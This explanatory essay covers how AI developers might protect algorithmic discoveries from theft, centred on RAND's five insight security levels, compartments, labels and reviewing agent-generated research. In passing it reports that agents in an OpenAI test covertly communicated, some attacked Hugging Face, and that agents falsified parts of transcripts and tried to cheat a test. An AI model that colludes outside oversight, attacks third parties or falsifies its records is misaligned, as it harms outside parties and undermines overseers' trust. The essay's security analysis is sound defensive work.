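Model weights are not yet safe. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections are designed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It says that neither it nor any other leading developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or nation-states with novel attacks. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as companies make it harder to extract a model's abilities through distillation and other methods. By the same logic, if developers secure their weights, thieves will have more reason to steal discoveries.

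The thresholds don't require any particular level of protection for discoveries. In practice, companies protect discoveries against outsiders to some extent, because the same security measures cover both discoveries and model weights. Protection is weakest against people and agents with legitimate access.

### Which to protect first

Aschenbrenner wanted companies to secure algorithmic secrets immediately and to have weight security that could withstand state attackers by the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. He argued that stealing GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have done little for China without knowledge of how they were made. But laboratories were already working on the breakthroughs that would lead to AGI, and a leak could not be undone. By his estimate, stealing these secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He added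 that the United States was restricting chip exports to raise Chinese developers' costs perhaps threefold, while losing algorithmic improvements of about the same size through poor security.

He thought the secrets could be kept. Thousands of people had access to them, but probably only dozens at each laboratory needed to know the details of a given breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms keep their advantage even though, as several people told him, an employee could give most of it away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging, but a trading firm does not need thousands of engineers to build a product around its strategy, and it has probably never been the top target of a state intelligence service.

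Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default if their secrets did not leak. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's preview, which counts against that expectation unless leaks helped DeepSeek, and he predicted leaks too. The public record does not establish whether they did, so the release is weak evidence for or against his argument for urgency.

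His order of priority was also temporary, since he did not think weights were less important in the long run. The scenario that worried him most was the theft of an automated researcher's weights just before an intelligence explosion, because China could use them at once to automate its own research. He also warned that securing weights would take years of preparation. Now that AI systems do a substantial part of the research at leading companies, his reasoning implies that both weights and discoveries need strong protection.

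A commenter on the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* wants model weights protected at WSL5, RAND's top security level, once AI makes AI research ten times faster. The commenter wants the same protection "quickly after that" for algorithmic secrets and for the company's internal systems, so that a foreign state could not secretly run its own weapons research on those systems. The commenter adds that such extreme security might not be the most important thing if only research labour increased tenfold and something else held up progress.

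The comment does not explain the order or define "quickly", but the illustrative model of the year after the theft suggests an answer to both. Under the model's assumptions, a company that secured its weights first would have about half a year before a continuing leak of discoveries became the greater loss, or less time if the thief started well behind.

Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that anyone could protect a file in daily use against such an attacker for two years, and thought that security strict enough to try would more or less shut the company down. If that is right, a company that protects its weights first could spend years on a defence that fails while its discoveries leak through easier routes. The commenter preferred to prepare for the consequences of theft.

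Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' separate scale for discoveries lets a developer choose different security levels for its weights and its discoveries, without prescribing an order. This suits companies better than either fixed order, because either asset can be worth much more than the other. A developer that releases its models openly has no reason to keep those weights secret afterwards, but it may still want to hide how it trained them. If another developer publishes most of its methods and owns far more hardware than its rivals, it may have little to lose except its weights.

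## Five levels of protection for discoveries

In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match each of their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to one of RAND's five attacker classes. Each level describes what a company would probably have to do if it wanted to protect a particular discovery from that class of attacker.

The company must decide for itself which discoveries deserve the effort. It must also decide which measures within a level to prioritize, because the study does not rank them.

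### How RAND built the levels

Before the May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, participants filled in worksheets on how feasible each attack method was and how well defences would work against it. Half of the 20 participants then met in person for two days, and the researchers interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

Experts filled in the worksheets with yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. The researchers then calculated "gap scores" by comparing the experts' ratings of the attackers' capability and the defences' strength. For example, if a method scored 4 for criminal groups and the ISL3 defences against it scored 2, the gap would suggest that ISL3 was too weak and needed another measure. If the method scored 1 and the defences 5, ISL3 might be imposing burdens for little benefit.

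Scores made this way may reflect agreement more than difficulty. A method could score 5 because nearly everyone thought it was possible, even if they also thought it would be hard. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartments and contains no scores.

The panel was also better placed to judge security than research. The most common specialities were security engineering and security leadership, with four people each, while one participant listed AI research and one listed AI safety. And the ratings predate most of the automation described earlier.

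### What each level adds

The table's third column counts the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at each level in their detailed list. It excludes measures inherited from lower levels or from RAND's levels for weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | New measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days | 5 | Hardly any |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks | 16 | Small |
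| ISL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | 37 | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | A standard operation by a state intelligence agency | 39 | Changes how the company works |
| ISL5 | A top-priority operation by a leading state | 10 | Security comes before research, without exceptions |

The number of measures a level adds is a poor guide to how burdensome that level is. ISL5 adds only ten, but one of them may require staff to live on site.

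**ISL1** is mostly ordinary precautions that a company would already need for its weights, such as disk encryption and a second login step besides the password. It adds measures such as keeping experimental models off the public internet, turning off macros (small programs inside office documents) and running attack-detection software on any computer that holds discoveries. Amateurs tend to scan for exposed systems or send the same malicious file to thousands of people, so these steps remove most of the weaknesses they could find.

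ISL1 does less about people who leave the company. The main new safeguard is a non-disclosure agreement that explicitly covers discoveries. Formal exit procedures, in which the company recovers devices and reminds people what they must keep secret, start at ISL2.

**ISL2** is meant to close the gaps that a competent hacker would look for. The company gives people access according to their roles, manages their phones and laptops centrally, and forbids them to send sensitive results by text message or personal email. It also reviews any plan to train a model on secret research notes, because a model that outsiders can query might repeat them. Anthropic's 2024 plan to restrict access to training techniques by role would fit this level.

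The most important change at ISL2 is that managers share sensitive results only with the teams that need them, so a thief who steals one account can open fewer files. This takes little effort, but it depends on managers' judgement, and no technical control stops a helpful colleague from sharing too much.

**ISL3** must protect against insiders, who already have access, so the company limits and monitors what they do. It labels files by sensitivity, and the operating system blocks copying labelled files to unapproved places. Monitoring software flags changes in each person's usual behavior, such as a sudden rise in downloads. Administrators get special rights for a particular task, and the rights then expire. Staff can't use their own computers for research or plug in USB drives, and the company limits screenshots and printing.

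An insider can still get around much of this with a phone camera. ISL3 stops people from connecting personal devices to research systems, but the rule keeping those devices out of secure research areas starts at ISL4. Below ISL4, an employee who photographs a summary page has a fair chance of getting away with it unless a colleague notices.

ISL3 is the highest level that falls within ordinary company practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare its requirements to what security-conscious defence contractors and firms in other regulated industries already do, and think leading AI developers could start implementing it today. They think many developers probably already meet ISL1 and ISL2, though they did not audit any.

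At **ISL4**, the company defends against an attacker who can plant an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery or pick up signals from outside the building. It disconnects the systems that run its most sensitive methods from the internet and bans Wi-Fi where people work on those methods. It holds sensitive conversations in soundproofed rooms. Opening the files on the most valuable discoveries requires at least two people.

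Some ISL4 measures help trace a leak. Each copy of a critical file carries a hidden marker identifying the person or team that received it. The company can also plant "canary traps", versions of a document with small deliberate differences, such as an altered setting in a training recipe. If an altered version turns up elsewhere, the company knows whose copy leaked. These measures are a stronger deterrent to an employee who fears being caught than to a foreign agency that never publishes what it steals.

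At ISL4, people with access to the most sensitive discoveries must also report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Staff need approval for foreign travel, and the security team reviews posts and papers that touch on sensitive work. People in powerful roles must take holidays, partly because a stand-in may notice something the usual person has been hiding.

At **ISL5**, the most sensitive work takes place in isolated buildings that meet the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms holding their most restricted material. Only people cleared by a single country's government, or vetted in an equivalent way, may see certain discoveries, which is a serious restriction in a field that recruits worldwide. Nobody may work remotely, and the rules make no exception when a system has failed and an outside specialist could fix it. RAND makes a weaker claim for ISL5 than for the other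 levels. It describes ISL4 as likely to stop most attacks in its class, but says only that one could plausibly claim the same for ISL5.

Companies probably start to need state help somewhere in these top two levels. A company can check references and monitor accounts, but it cannot grant a government clearance or check a job applicant against an intelligence agency's files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need ISL4 or ISL5 to start early, because secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years. Many discoveries will be out of date by then, so a company that waits until it has a discovery worth protecting at ISL5 will be too late to protect it. It has to build for discoveries it has not yet made.

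### Why compartments replace the vault

A company can keep its weights in something like a vault, but researchers have to read discoveries, discuss them and combine them with other methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore center their scheme on compartments. The company divides its discoveries into separate bodies of information, each open only to the people who need it. It might separate network designs from methods of processing data, or current techniques from plans for future research. The experts wanted to ensure that one compromised person or computer exposes only part of what the company knows.

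Dean's figures, discussed above, can be used to estimate how much this helps. If 1,000 people can see everything and 0.5% of them are compromised, the chance that someone can leak all of it is about 99%. If the company instead splits the same people and discoveries into ten equal compartments, each has 100 people and a 39% chance of including someone compromised. On average, about four compartments are exposed. The chance that all ten are exposed is about 1 in 10,000.

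Compartments reduce how much the company loses, but it will still almost certainly lose something because it has the same number of spies. Compartments would not be enough to meet Dean's one-kilobyte standard.

The benefit also shrinks quickly if people need to see more than one compartment. If every researcher belonged to two of the ten, each compartment would have 200 people and a 63% chance of exposure, so about six would be exposed instead of four. This is why ISL5 bars people from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The restriction is especially awkward in AI research, where a change to the training data may affect which network design works best.

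An attacker who knows the boundaries between compartments can also recruit one person in each compartment it cares about. This is slower and riskier than recruiting one person who knows everything, but a state running an operation for several years may be willing to do it.

### One question about a training recipe

RAND's study illustrates the levels with a fictional company, FrontierOrg. One of its teams has a training recipe that needs far less computing power than competitors' recipes to reach the same level of ability. Dr. Chen works on another team, which selects training data. She wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data so her team can decide what to collect next.

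| Protection | What Dr. Chen receives | What an intruder in her account obtains |
|---|---|---|
| None | The full recipe, in a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | The full recipe, in the other team's files | The full recipe and the other teams' research files |
| ISL2 | A summary from the other team's leader | The summary and her own team's files |
| ISL3 | A cleaned-up summary, through a monitored channel | The same, with a risk of setting off an alarm by asking for more |
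| ISL4 | A summary marked as her copy, after two people approve it | The same, with a marker that could reveal the source of the leak |
| ISL5 | A summary carried by hand from another secure building | The same, but only after getting into her isolated facility |

With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into the chat, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. Nobody records who has read it. An intruder can get it through any account in the channel, not just Dr. Chen's.

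At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its messages and keeps its documents on managed systems. These measures make it harder to get into an account but don't limit what the account can open. An intruder with Dr. Chen's password and a way past the second login step can browse the company's research as freely as she can.

Moving up to ISL2, one of the cheapest levels, adds the most protection against this theft. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the leader of the training team, who sends a summary of how the recipe responds to different mixes of data. Her account never contains the recipe itself. But an intruder could write to the team leader in her name and invent a reason to need the full recipe. Whether that works depends on how careful the team leader is.

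ISL3 makes the same request harder to abuse. The training team's compartment now has the codeword ALPINE, and Dr. Chen's has the codeword SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE must authorise the transfer, and an ALPINE researcher removes the techniques and settings from the summary. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. The alert is a false alarm, but someone has to spend time checking it. An intruder who asked several compartments for material would set off more alerts.

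At ISL4, the two compartments use different encryption keys, so an intruder who controlled every SUMMIT server still could not read ALPINE's files. The operating system also tracks anything Dr. Chen writes using the summary and applies the same copying limits to it.

At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Administrators pass on her request without seeing its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it to a handover point on removable media. If the answer raises another question, the process starts again.

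An attacker who controls all of SUMMIT's systems at ISL4 or ISL5 can learn a little about ALPINE from the summary stored there, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the attacker learns nothing. The summary doesn't contain the recipe, but the relationship between efficiency and data could itself be a discovery, and a rival might use it to guess what kind of method produced it. The attacker also gets whatever secrets Dr. Chen's own team has made available to her. SUMMIT has to rely on its other defences to protect those secrets, because the compartments only protect ALPINE from a break-in at SUMMIT.

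At ISL2, an intruder with one stolen password can no longer access the recipe. ISL3 to ISL5 are meant for stronger attackers, and make it harder to deceive the people who share information, take over the systems that separate the teams, or recruit someone inside ALPINE.

### Why equal numbers do not mean equal effort

Each insight level includes the measures of the weight level with the same number and adds more, so ISL3 takes more effort than WSL3. A company at WSL3 that wants to reach ISL3 would still have to introduce the new measures from ISL1, ISL2 and ISL3, up to 58 in all, though it may already have some of them.

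Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company could reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its discoveries if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights. Taken literally, the scheme rules out choosing ISL4 for discoveries and WSL2 for weights, because a company at ISL4 must also have the WSL4 measures.

This works poorly for a developer that publishes its weights but keeps its training methods secret. Such a developer would still need the parts of WSL4 that protect its network, staff and buildings, but not those that guard the weight file. It would do better to select from the weight level's requirements than to meet them all.

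If a company keeps its weights secret, it makes sense to include the measures that protect them. Otherwise, a thief could bypass even elaborate compartments by stealing the model and inferring some of the methods from it.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts largely agreed on what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2. They also agreed that discoveries should be compartmentalized and that companies should invest in measures against insider threats and recruitment by spies. The agreement on compartmentalizing is the most significant, because compartmentalizing would require AI companies to give up some of the open discussion that researchers are used to.

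Participants disagreed about physical security. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, but most with an intelligence background considered them essential for defending against states. Each group may have been judging by the attacks it knew best. People who defend companies mostly see stolen passwords and unpatched software, while intelligence officers know of operations that never become public.

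The levels partly settle this by distinguishing between types of attacker. The only physical measure ISL3 adds is to stop outsiders from seeing screens and whiteboards through windows. Most of the others come at ISL4, where the attacker is a state, so a company worried only about criminals can skip them. But a company that expects state attackers cannot tell from the study how much safety a shielded room would add compared with, say, better vetting.

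The other dispute was about whether the discoveries were valuable enough to justify the productivity lost to strong security. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would reduce productivity substantially. Security experts can't settle that question alone, because it depends on how long a discovery stays useful and how much a rival could do with it.

### Labels for information and for people

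RAND's ISL3 requires a company to label its research by sensitivity. METR, which AI developers trust with their secrets, already does something similar. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, for material such as non-public access to models and METR's relationships with developers. The levels are mainly meant to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems, but limiting who knows what also reduces the risk from insiders.

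The industry task force that Thiergart co-leads uses a five-step scale for a different purpose. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what a laboratory would need to withstand the most capable states. The task force wants developers to be able to reach that standard by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

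The draft's sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, work much like security clearances and depend on a person's access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. Someone at SenL-1 goes through basic checks and signs a standard non-disclosure agreement. At SenL-5, the company interviews the person and their references, closely monitors their work on restricted systems, and may limit what they do after leaving. A separate framework document defines the levels in detail.

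The numbers on the two scales do not correspond. An ISL describes the strongest attacker that a company's protections as a whole should withstand, while a SenL describes how closely the company must vet and monitor one person. A company at ISL5 could employ people at all five sensitivity levels.

Thiergart and colleagues regard their levels as the best private substitute for government clearances, but they leave open whether any private vetting is good enough against a leading state. RAND's experts had the same concern about the top levels. Under the draft, every place from which someone can use the protected network must be inside a hardened area, and only people with SenL-5 may be there without an escort. A company would therefore have to clear nearly all of its researchers to the highest level, assign escorts to the rest, or let far fewer people do the research.

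Unlike RAND's scheme, the draft puts its strongest internal barrier around the weights. It also counts research that could help an adversary build a comparable model as an asset to protect, and it disconnects the whole network from the outside world. But within that network, the weights sit in separate enclaves that strictly limit outgoing data and the software that may run there. AI models run their experiments outside the enclaves, under looser rules that allow quick trials of new code. Someone who got into the wider network could find a good deal of the company's latest research without reaching the weights.

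A developer could also meet the draft's building requirements without designing against the theft of discoveries. Thiergart and colleagues let a company choose physical measures based on whether it is worried only about weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, AI systems acting on their own and stolen algorithms. For a laboratory whose models do much of its research, the narrower choice would leave out the discoveries those models produce.

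## Protecting research that machines produce in volume

RAND's insight levels assume that someone at the company knows a discovery exists and has decided how well to protect it. That is reasonable when a team of people has spent months on a training recipe. But when thousands of agents run experiments day and night, nobody reads most of the results on the day they appear, so the company first has to find the discoveries worth protecting.

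### How much agents produce

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Reviewing them at one minute each would take a person about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks.

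METR also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. The transcripts were so long that METR's three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the investigated agents' communication was missing from the data. Those agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to improve AI training, but a developer could face a similar volume of records if it wanted to know what its research agents had told one another.

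OpenAI has also had trouble checking results that it wanted to publish. On 6 October it released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of the company's chatbot. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented only ten results.

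The 722 manuscripts were the ones OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI still withdrew three of them within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, and revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Training methods are harder to check because no program can prove that a method that works in a small experiment will also work in a full-sized training run.

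### One result from creation to deletion

Suppose an agent finds that presenting the training data in a different order cuts the computation a model needs by 8%. The table shows how this result would move through a typical laboratory. The shared memory is a searchable store of notes that lets agents build on one another's work.

| Stage | Who or what can read it | Control | How the control can fail |
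|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | The agent, the monitoring system, engineers who debug the run | Restricted logs; a monitor that can pause the agent | The monitor doesn't recognise that the finding is valuable |
| Code branch | Agents and engineers on the project, coding assistants | Access by project | The team abandons the branch but never deletes it |
| Experiment log | The project team, anyone who can open the results dashboard | A label on every run; limits on export | The name of the run gives away the method |
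| Summary | Managers and neighbouring teams | Approval before it leaves the compartment | It collects many minor results on one valuable page |
| Shared memory | Every agent with permission to search it | Search results limited to the agent's task | Old notes have the wrong label or none |
| Training run | The systems that assemble and run the code, and the engineers who repair them | Assembly of the code only for that run | The run needs nearly all the discoveries at once |
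| Release or deletion | The public, or ideally nobody | Review before release; erasure of every copy | A backup survives, or a model has already learned the result |

At the first stage, OpenAI's whole-run monitoring can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then had to tune it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The monitor flags agents that break rules, so it would not flag an agent that makes a valuable discovery while following them.

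The transcript may also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that security logs at ISL4 be kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. A company could store records of what its agents read and wrote the same way, and have a separate system write them.

A summary can misdescribe what the agent did. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a valid solution. If a laboratory's summary differed from its code in the same way,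 a reviewer who read only the summary could assign the wrong level of protection.

Copies build up at every stage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list experimental branches, abandoned code and checkpoints (saved versions of a partly trained model) among the places where sensitive methods may remain. At ISL4, working copies expire automatically, for example when a project ends. A company can also encrypt every copy of a result with the same key and later destroy the key, which makes them all unreadable at once. Copies made outside the encrypted system would still be readable. A company also can't undo publication, as OpenAI found when one of its agents posted PowerCool.

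### Labels that follow the result

If the system that starts a job labels everything the job produces, a company does not have to rely on agents to judge their own work. In the RAND scheme, a file's label records its compartment, its sensitivity and how people may handle it. From ISL4 onward, copies, exports and intermediate files inherit the label.

The system can identify which project a job belongs to, but it can't predict what the agent will find. Agents may even choose their own research questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because they doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. A company whose agents set their own research questions would have to label results provisionally and correct the labels later.

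Under the simplest inheritance rule, a new file takes the highest label of anything the agent read while making it. This is safe, but it soon puts the highest label on almost everything. If 1% of existing files have the top label and an agent reads 20 of them at random, there is an 18% chance that its new file inherits that label (1 − 0.99^20). If another agent then reads 20 files made this way, the chance is 98%. Real agents don't choose files at random, but any agent that reads widely has the same problem.

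The company therefore needs a way to lower labels, such as the cleaned-up summary that Dr. Chen received. An automated system could prepare such summaries for agents, but if it failed to remove an important setting, the agents would receive that setting under a lower label.

The highest-label rule can also give too little protection. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing, a discovery that saves 1% and stays useful for six months is worth $5 million. Seventy such discoveries, if their savings compounded, would halve the computation needed and save $250 million over the same six months. A file containing all seventy needs a higher label than any of its sources, so labels also have to reflect the combined value of a file's contents.

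Recording which results derive from which also makes errors easier to correct. The groups in OpenAI's mathematics release can contain a main result, its consequences, supporting arguments and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces the three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. A laboratory could use similar links to raise the labels on everything derived from a result that proved more valuable than it first seemed. But the links need protection too, because a thief could use them to find the results that most later work depends on.

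A project's name can be sensitive. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, warned in September 2026 that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI effort to solve it. RAND's scheme uses codewords that reveal nothing about what a compartment contains, and treats the list of their meanings as sensitive.

### Deciding which results matter

To decide how well to protect the fictional 8% discovery, the company first repeats the experiment several times to check that the saving was not due to chance. It then tests the method with 10 and 100 times as much computing power, which costs $11,000 in total if the original experiment cost $100. A saving that shrinks from 8% to 6% and then to 4% would disappear at 10,000 times the original scale if the trend continued. A saving that stays at 8% is worth $40 million over six months to the developer with the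 $1 billion budget.

A thief with a quarter of that budget would save $10 million, about the cost of one OC4 operation by a state intelligence agency, which would be a reason to consider ISL4. Since one operation could steal many discoveries, the company should base the level on the total value of everything it keeps together. RAND's labels also reflect security risks, so a method that made weapons research easier could need strong protection even if it saved no computing power.

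No company could put every result through all these checks. Suppose, again for illustration, that its agents produce 10,000 results a day and 10 of them matter. An automated screen catches 95% of the important results and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average, it misses one important result every two days and sends about 209 results a day to human reviewers, of which only about one in 22 matters (9.5 correctly flagged and 199.8 wrongly flagged). At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 52 hours a day, enough work for about seven reviewers.

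The company can adjust the screen to miss fewer important results, but the number of false alarms then rises quickly:

| Share of important results caught | Share of others wrongly flagged | Important results missed | Sent to review each day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | Two a day | 58 | 2 |
| 95% | 2% | One every 2 days | 209 | 7 |
| 99% | 10% | One every 10 days | 1,009 | 34 |

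A company spending $1 billion a year on computing could afford even 34 reviewers. But the reviewers would need to be good enough to recognise a new discovery, so using them would take skilled people away from research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that when the company tested a model on ten research-level mathematics problems, correctness was hard to establish without expert review. More reviewers also mean more insiders. At the 0.5% rate Dean assumed, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 3% with seven reviewers to 16% with 34.

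Fifteen minutes is probably enough to read a summary and look at a chart, but not to read what the agent did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* collected 6,390 transcripts from nine models, and many were over 10,000 words long. Reading 10,000 words takes about 40 minutes at 250 words a minute. The company would need about 19 reviewers instead of seven if they read a transcript of that length for every flagged result. The models in that study came out no later than May 2025, and newer agents can work for much longer.

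Some important results will take far longer to review. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a central theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. A training method that waited months for a similar review might be out of date before the company decided how to protect it, and it would need strong protection until then.

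The 95% figure is also hard for a company to measure. On these assumptions, the screen leaves 9,791 results unflagged each day and misses one important result every two days. An auditor who checked 100 of the unflagged results at random each day would find a missed discovery about once every 200 days. The company could test the screen faster by adding known discoveries to the stream and counting how many it flags. If it flagged 95 out of 100, the true rate for discoveries of that kind would probably be between 89% and 98%. But the screen might do worse on new kinds of discovery, or on methods that look useless until someone tries them at a larger scale.

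### What failed experiments give away

Most of the other 9,990 results are failures or tiny improvements, but a rival who saw them together would still learn where not to look. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included the importance of knowing what does not work among the categories they used to analyse their workshop.

Suppose fifty ideas look promising in small experiments, but only five work at large scale, and each large test costs $2 million. The leader spends $100 million testing all fifty. A rival with the same fifty ideas steals only the records of the 45 failures. It then has five ideas left to test, which costs $10 million. Records of failed large tests therefore need about as much protection as records of successes if the rival has most of the same ideas.

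Individual failures from small experiments are less valuable because a rival can repeat each experiment cheaply. OpenAI did not publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that it should publish them. Such a list would help mathematicians judge which problems are still out of reach for AI. A list of failed training methods would help a rival laboratory in much the same way.

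Storing unflagged results on an ordinary shared drive is therefore risky. A company could instead keep all its agents' research at ISL3 and use the screen only to decide which results should move to ISL4. The 180 or so important results that the screen misses each year would then still have some protection against criminals and insiders. However, ISL3's rules would also apply to the unimportant results.

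### AI reviewers

A company could also use AI systems to review the results. METR spent about $400,000 in free computing credits on its OpenAI investigation, or about $300 for each of its 1,300 transcripts. At that price, reviewing 209 flagged results would cost about $64,000 a day, and reviewing all 10,000 would cost $3 million. The cost might be much lower, because METR also used the credits for experiments and its transcripts were unusually long. A cheap model could read everything and pass the difficult cases to a more expensive one.

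Even researchers who specialise in this work have sometimes analysed only part of their data. In *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, presented at a conference, Kirgis (2025) described a Princeton collection of 25,000 agent runs. An automated analysis had covered 2,184 of them, or 9%.

The greater difficulty is that an AI reviewer that screens every result must be able to read every compartment, which no researcher can do at the higher levels. It also produces a daily list of the discoveries it rates most valuable, so a thief who got the list would not have to search through 10,000 results.

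The company can reduce this risk by running a separate reviewer in each compartment. Each reviewer keeps no memory between results and sends out only a label. But a reviewer that sees one compartment can't detect when a modest result would become important if combined with a method from another. If all the reviewers are copies of the same model, they are also likely to miss the same things.

### What each agent may read

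An agent that can read only what it needs for its task can't leak the rest. Under RAND's scheme, access at ISL3 depends on attributes such as a person's role, project and location. A company could give each agent a temporary identity with access only to the files for one job, and cancel that identity when the job ends. If the shared memory holds 100,000 notes and the agent needs 50, a mistake by that agent can expose at most 0.05% of them.

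This works well for narrow tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, but an agent looking for new ideas can't say in advance which 50 notes it will need. It could send a request to the team that owns the information, as Dr. Chen did, but people could not answer that many requests. If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used platform made one request a day, and a person spent five minutes on each, the company would need more than 300 people to answer them, so software would have to approve most requests.

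Coding assistants need similar limits because they can leak methods between projects. An assistant should search with the permissions of the person or agent asking, not with its own. ISL4 also bars developers who work on sensitive discoveries from using assistants that send data to an outside company.

Separate permissions don't isolate agents that share other systems. OpenAI's 1,200 agents communicated through an internal service that they all used for another purpose. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages, according to METR. A research discovery could spread just as fast, before a reviewer opened the first flagged file. This is one reason ISL4 requires companies to remove most of the databases and services that sensitive compartments share.

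### Bringing the discoveries together

Compartments limit what a thief can take, but they also limit which discoveries researchers can try together. Twenty discoveries form 190 pairs, and each pair may work better or worse than its two parts would suggest. The number of pairs that a team can test inside its own compartment falls quickly as the company adds compartments:

| Compartments | Discoveries in each | Pairs that teams can test | Share of all pairs |
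|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 190 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 47% |
| 5 | 4 | 30 | 16% |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 5% |

A company can't assume that the gains add up without running these tests. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was far smaller than expected from the individual gains. The items in many of the table's pairs may have little effect on each other, but the company won't know which pairs until it tests them.

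The company could let a small group of agents in an isolated environment test all the combinations of methods. Other teams would submit their methods and receive only a score. Agents suit this role better than people because the company can start a new agent for each test and delete its working files afterwards, while a researcher would remember all twenty methods. But the isolated environment would contain everything a thief wanted, so it would need the strongest protection in the company.

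The final training run brings most of the discoveries together. To shorten their exposure, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend assembling sensitive components only when a job starts, and deleting the assembled version or restricting access to it afterwards. They include this in ISL3, along with measures that stop a computer from saving its working memory to disk.

This protects short jobs much better than long ones, because the complete set of methods exists for as long as the job runs, which could be an hour for a test or three months for a training run. During a long run, engineers may also need to read parts of it whenever something breaks. The company can leave out some components, such as the data filter, by filtering the training data beforehand in a separate compartment and sending only the filtered data to the training system. But the design of the network and the rules for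 adjusting its weights have to be present throughout.

Preparing the final training run would also trigger one of RAND's alarms, because it involves repeatedly copying files from several compartments to a single place. At ISL3, this pattern should raise an alert because it may mean that someone is collecting secrets. Exempting the training system would weaken monitoring where a theft would do the most damage. A better approach is to list in advance which files the run needs and raise an alert if the system copies anything else.

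### Discoveries inside the weights

A developer may want to train its next automated researcher on records of its earlier research. If this works, the new model can use the company's methods without looking them up. ISL2 requires a review of such plans, and RAND's scheme also keeps models trained on highly sensitive discoveries within the same security boundary as the original material.

Under the inheritance rule, the model would take the highest label of anything in its training data. A model trained on the whole company's research could then serve only people and agents with permission to see all of it. File permissions can't solve this, because they control which files an agent can open, and the company has no equally reliable way to stop a model from using what it has learned. Deleting the original notes doesn't remove the knowledge from the model, so the company may have to retrain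 an earlier version.

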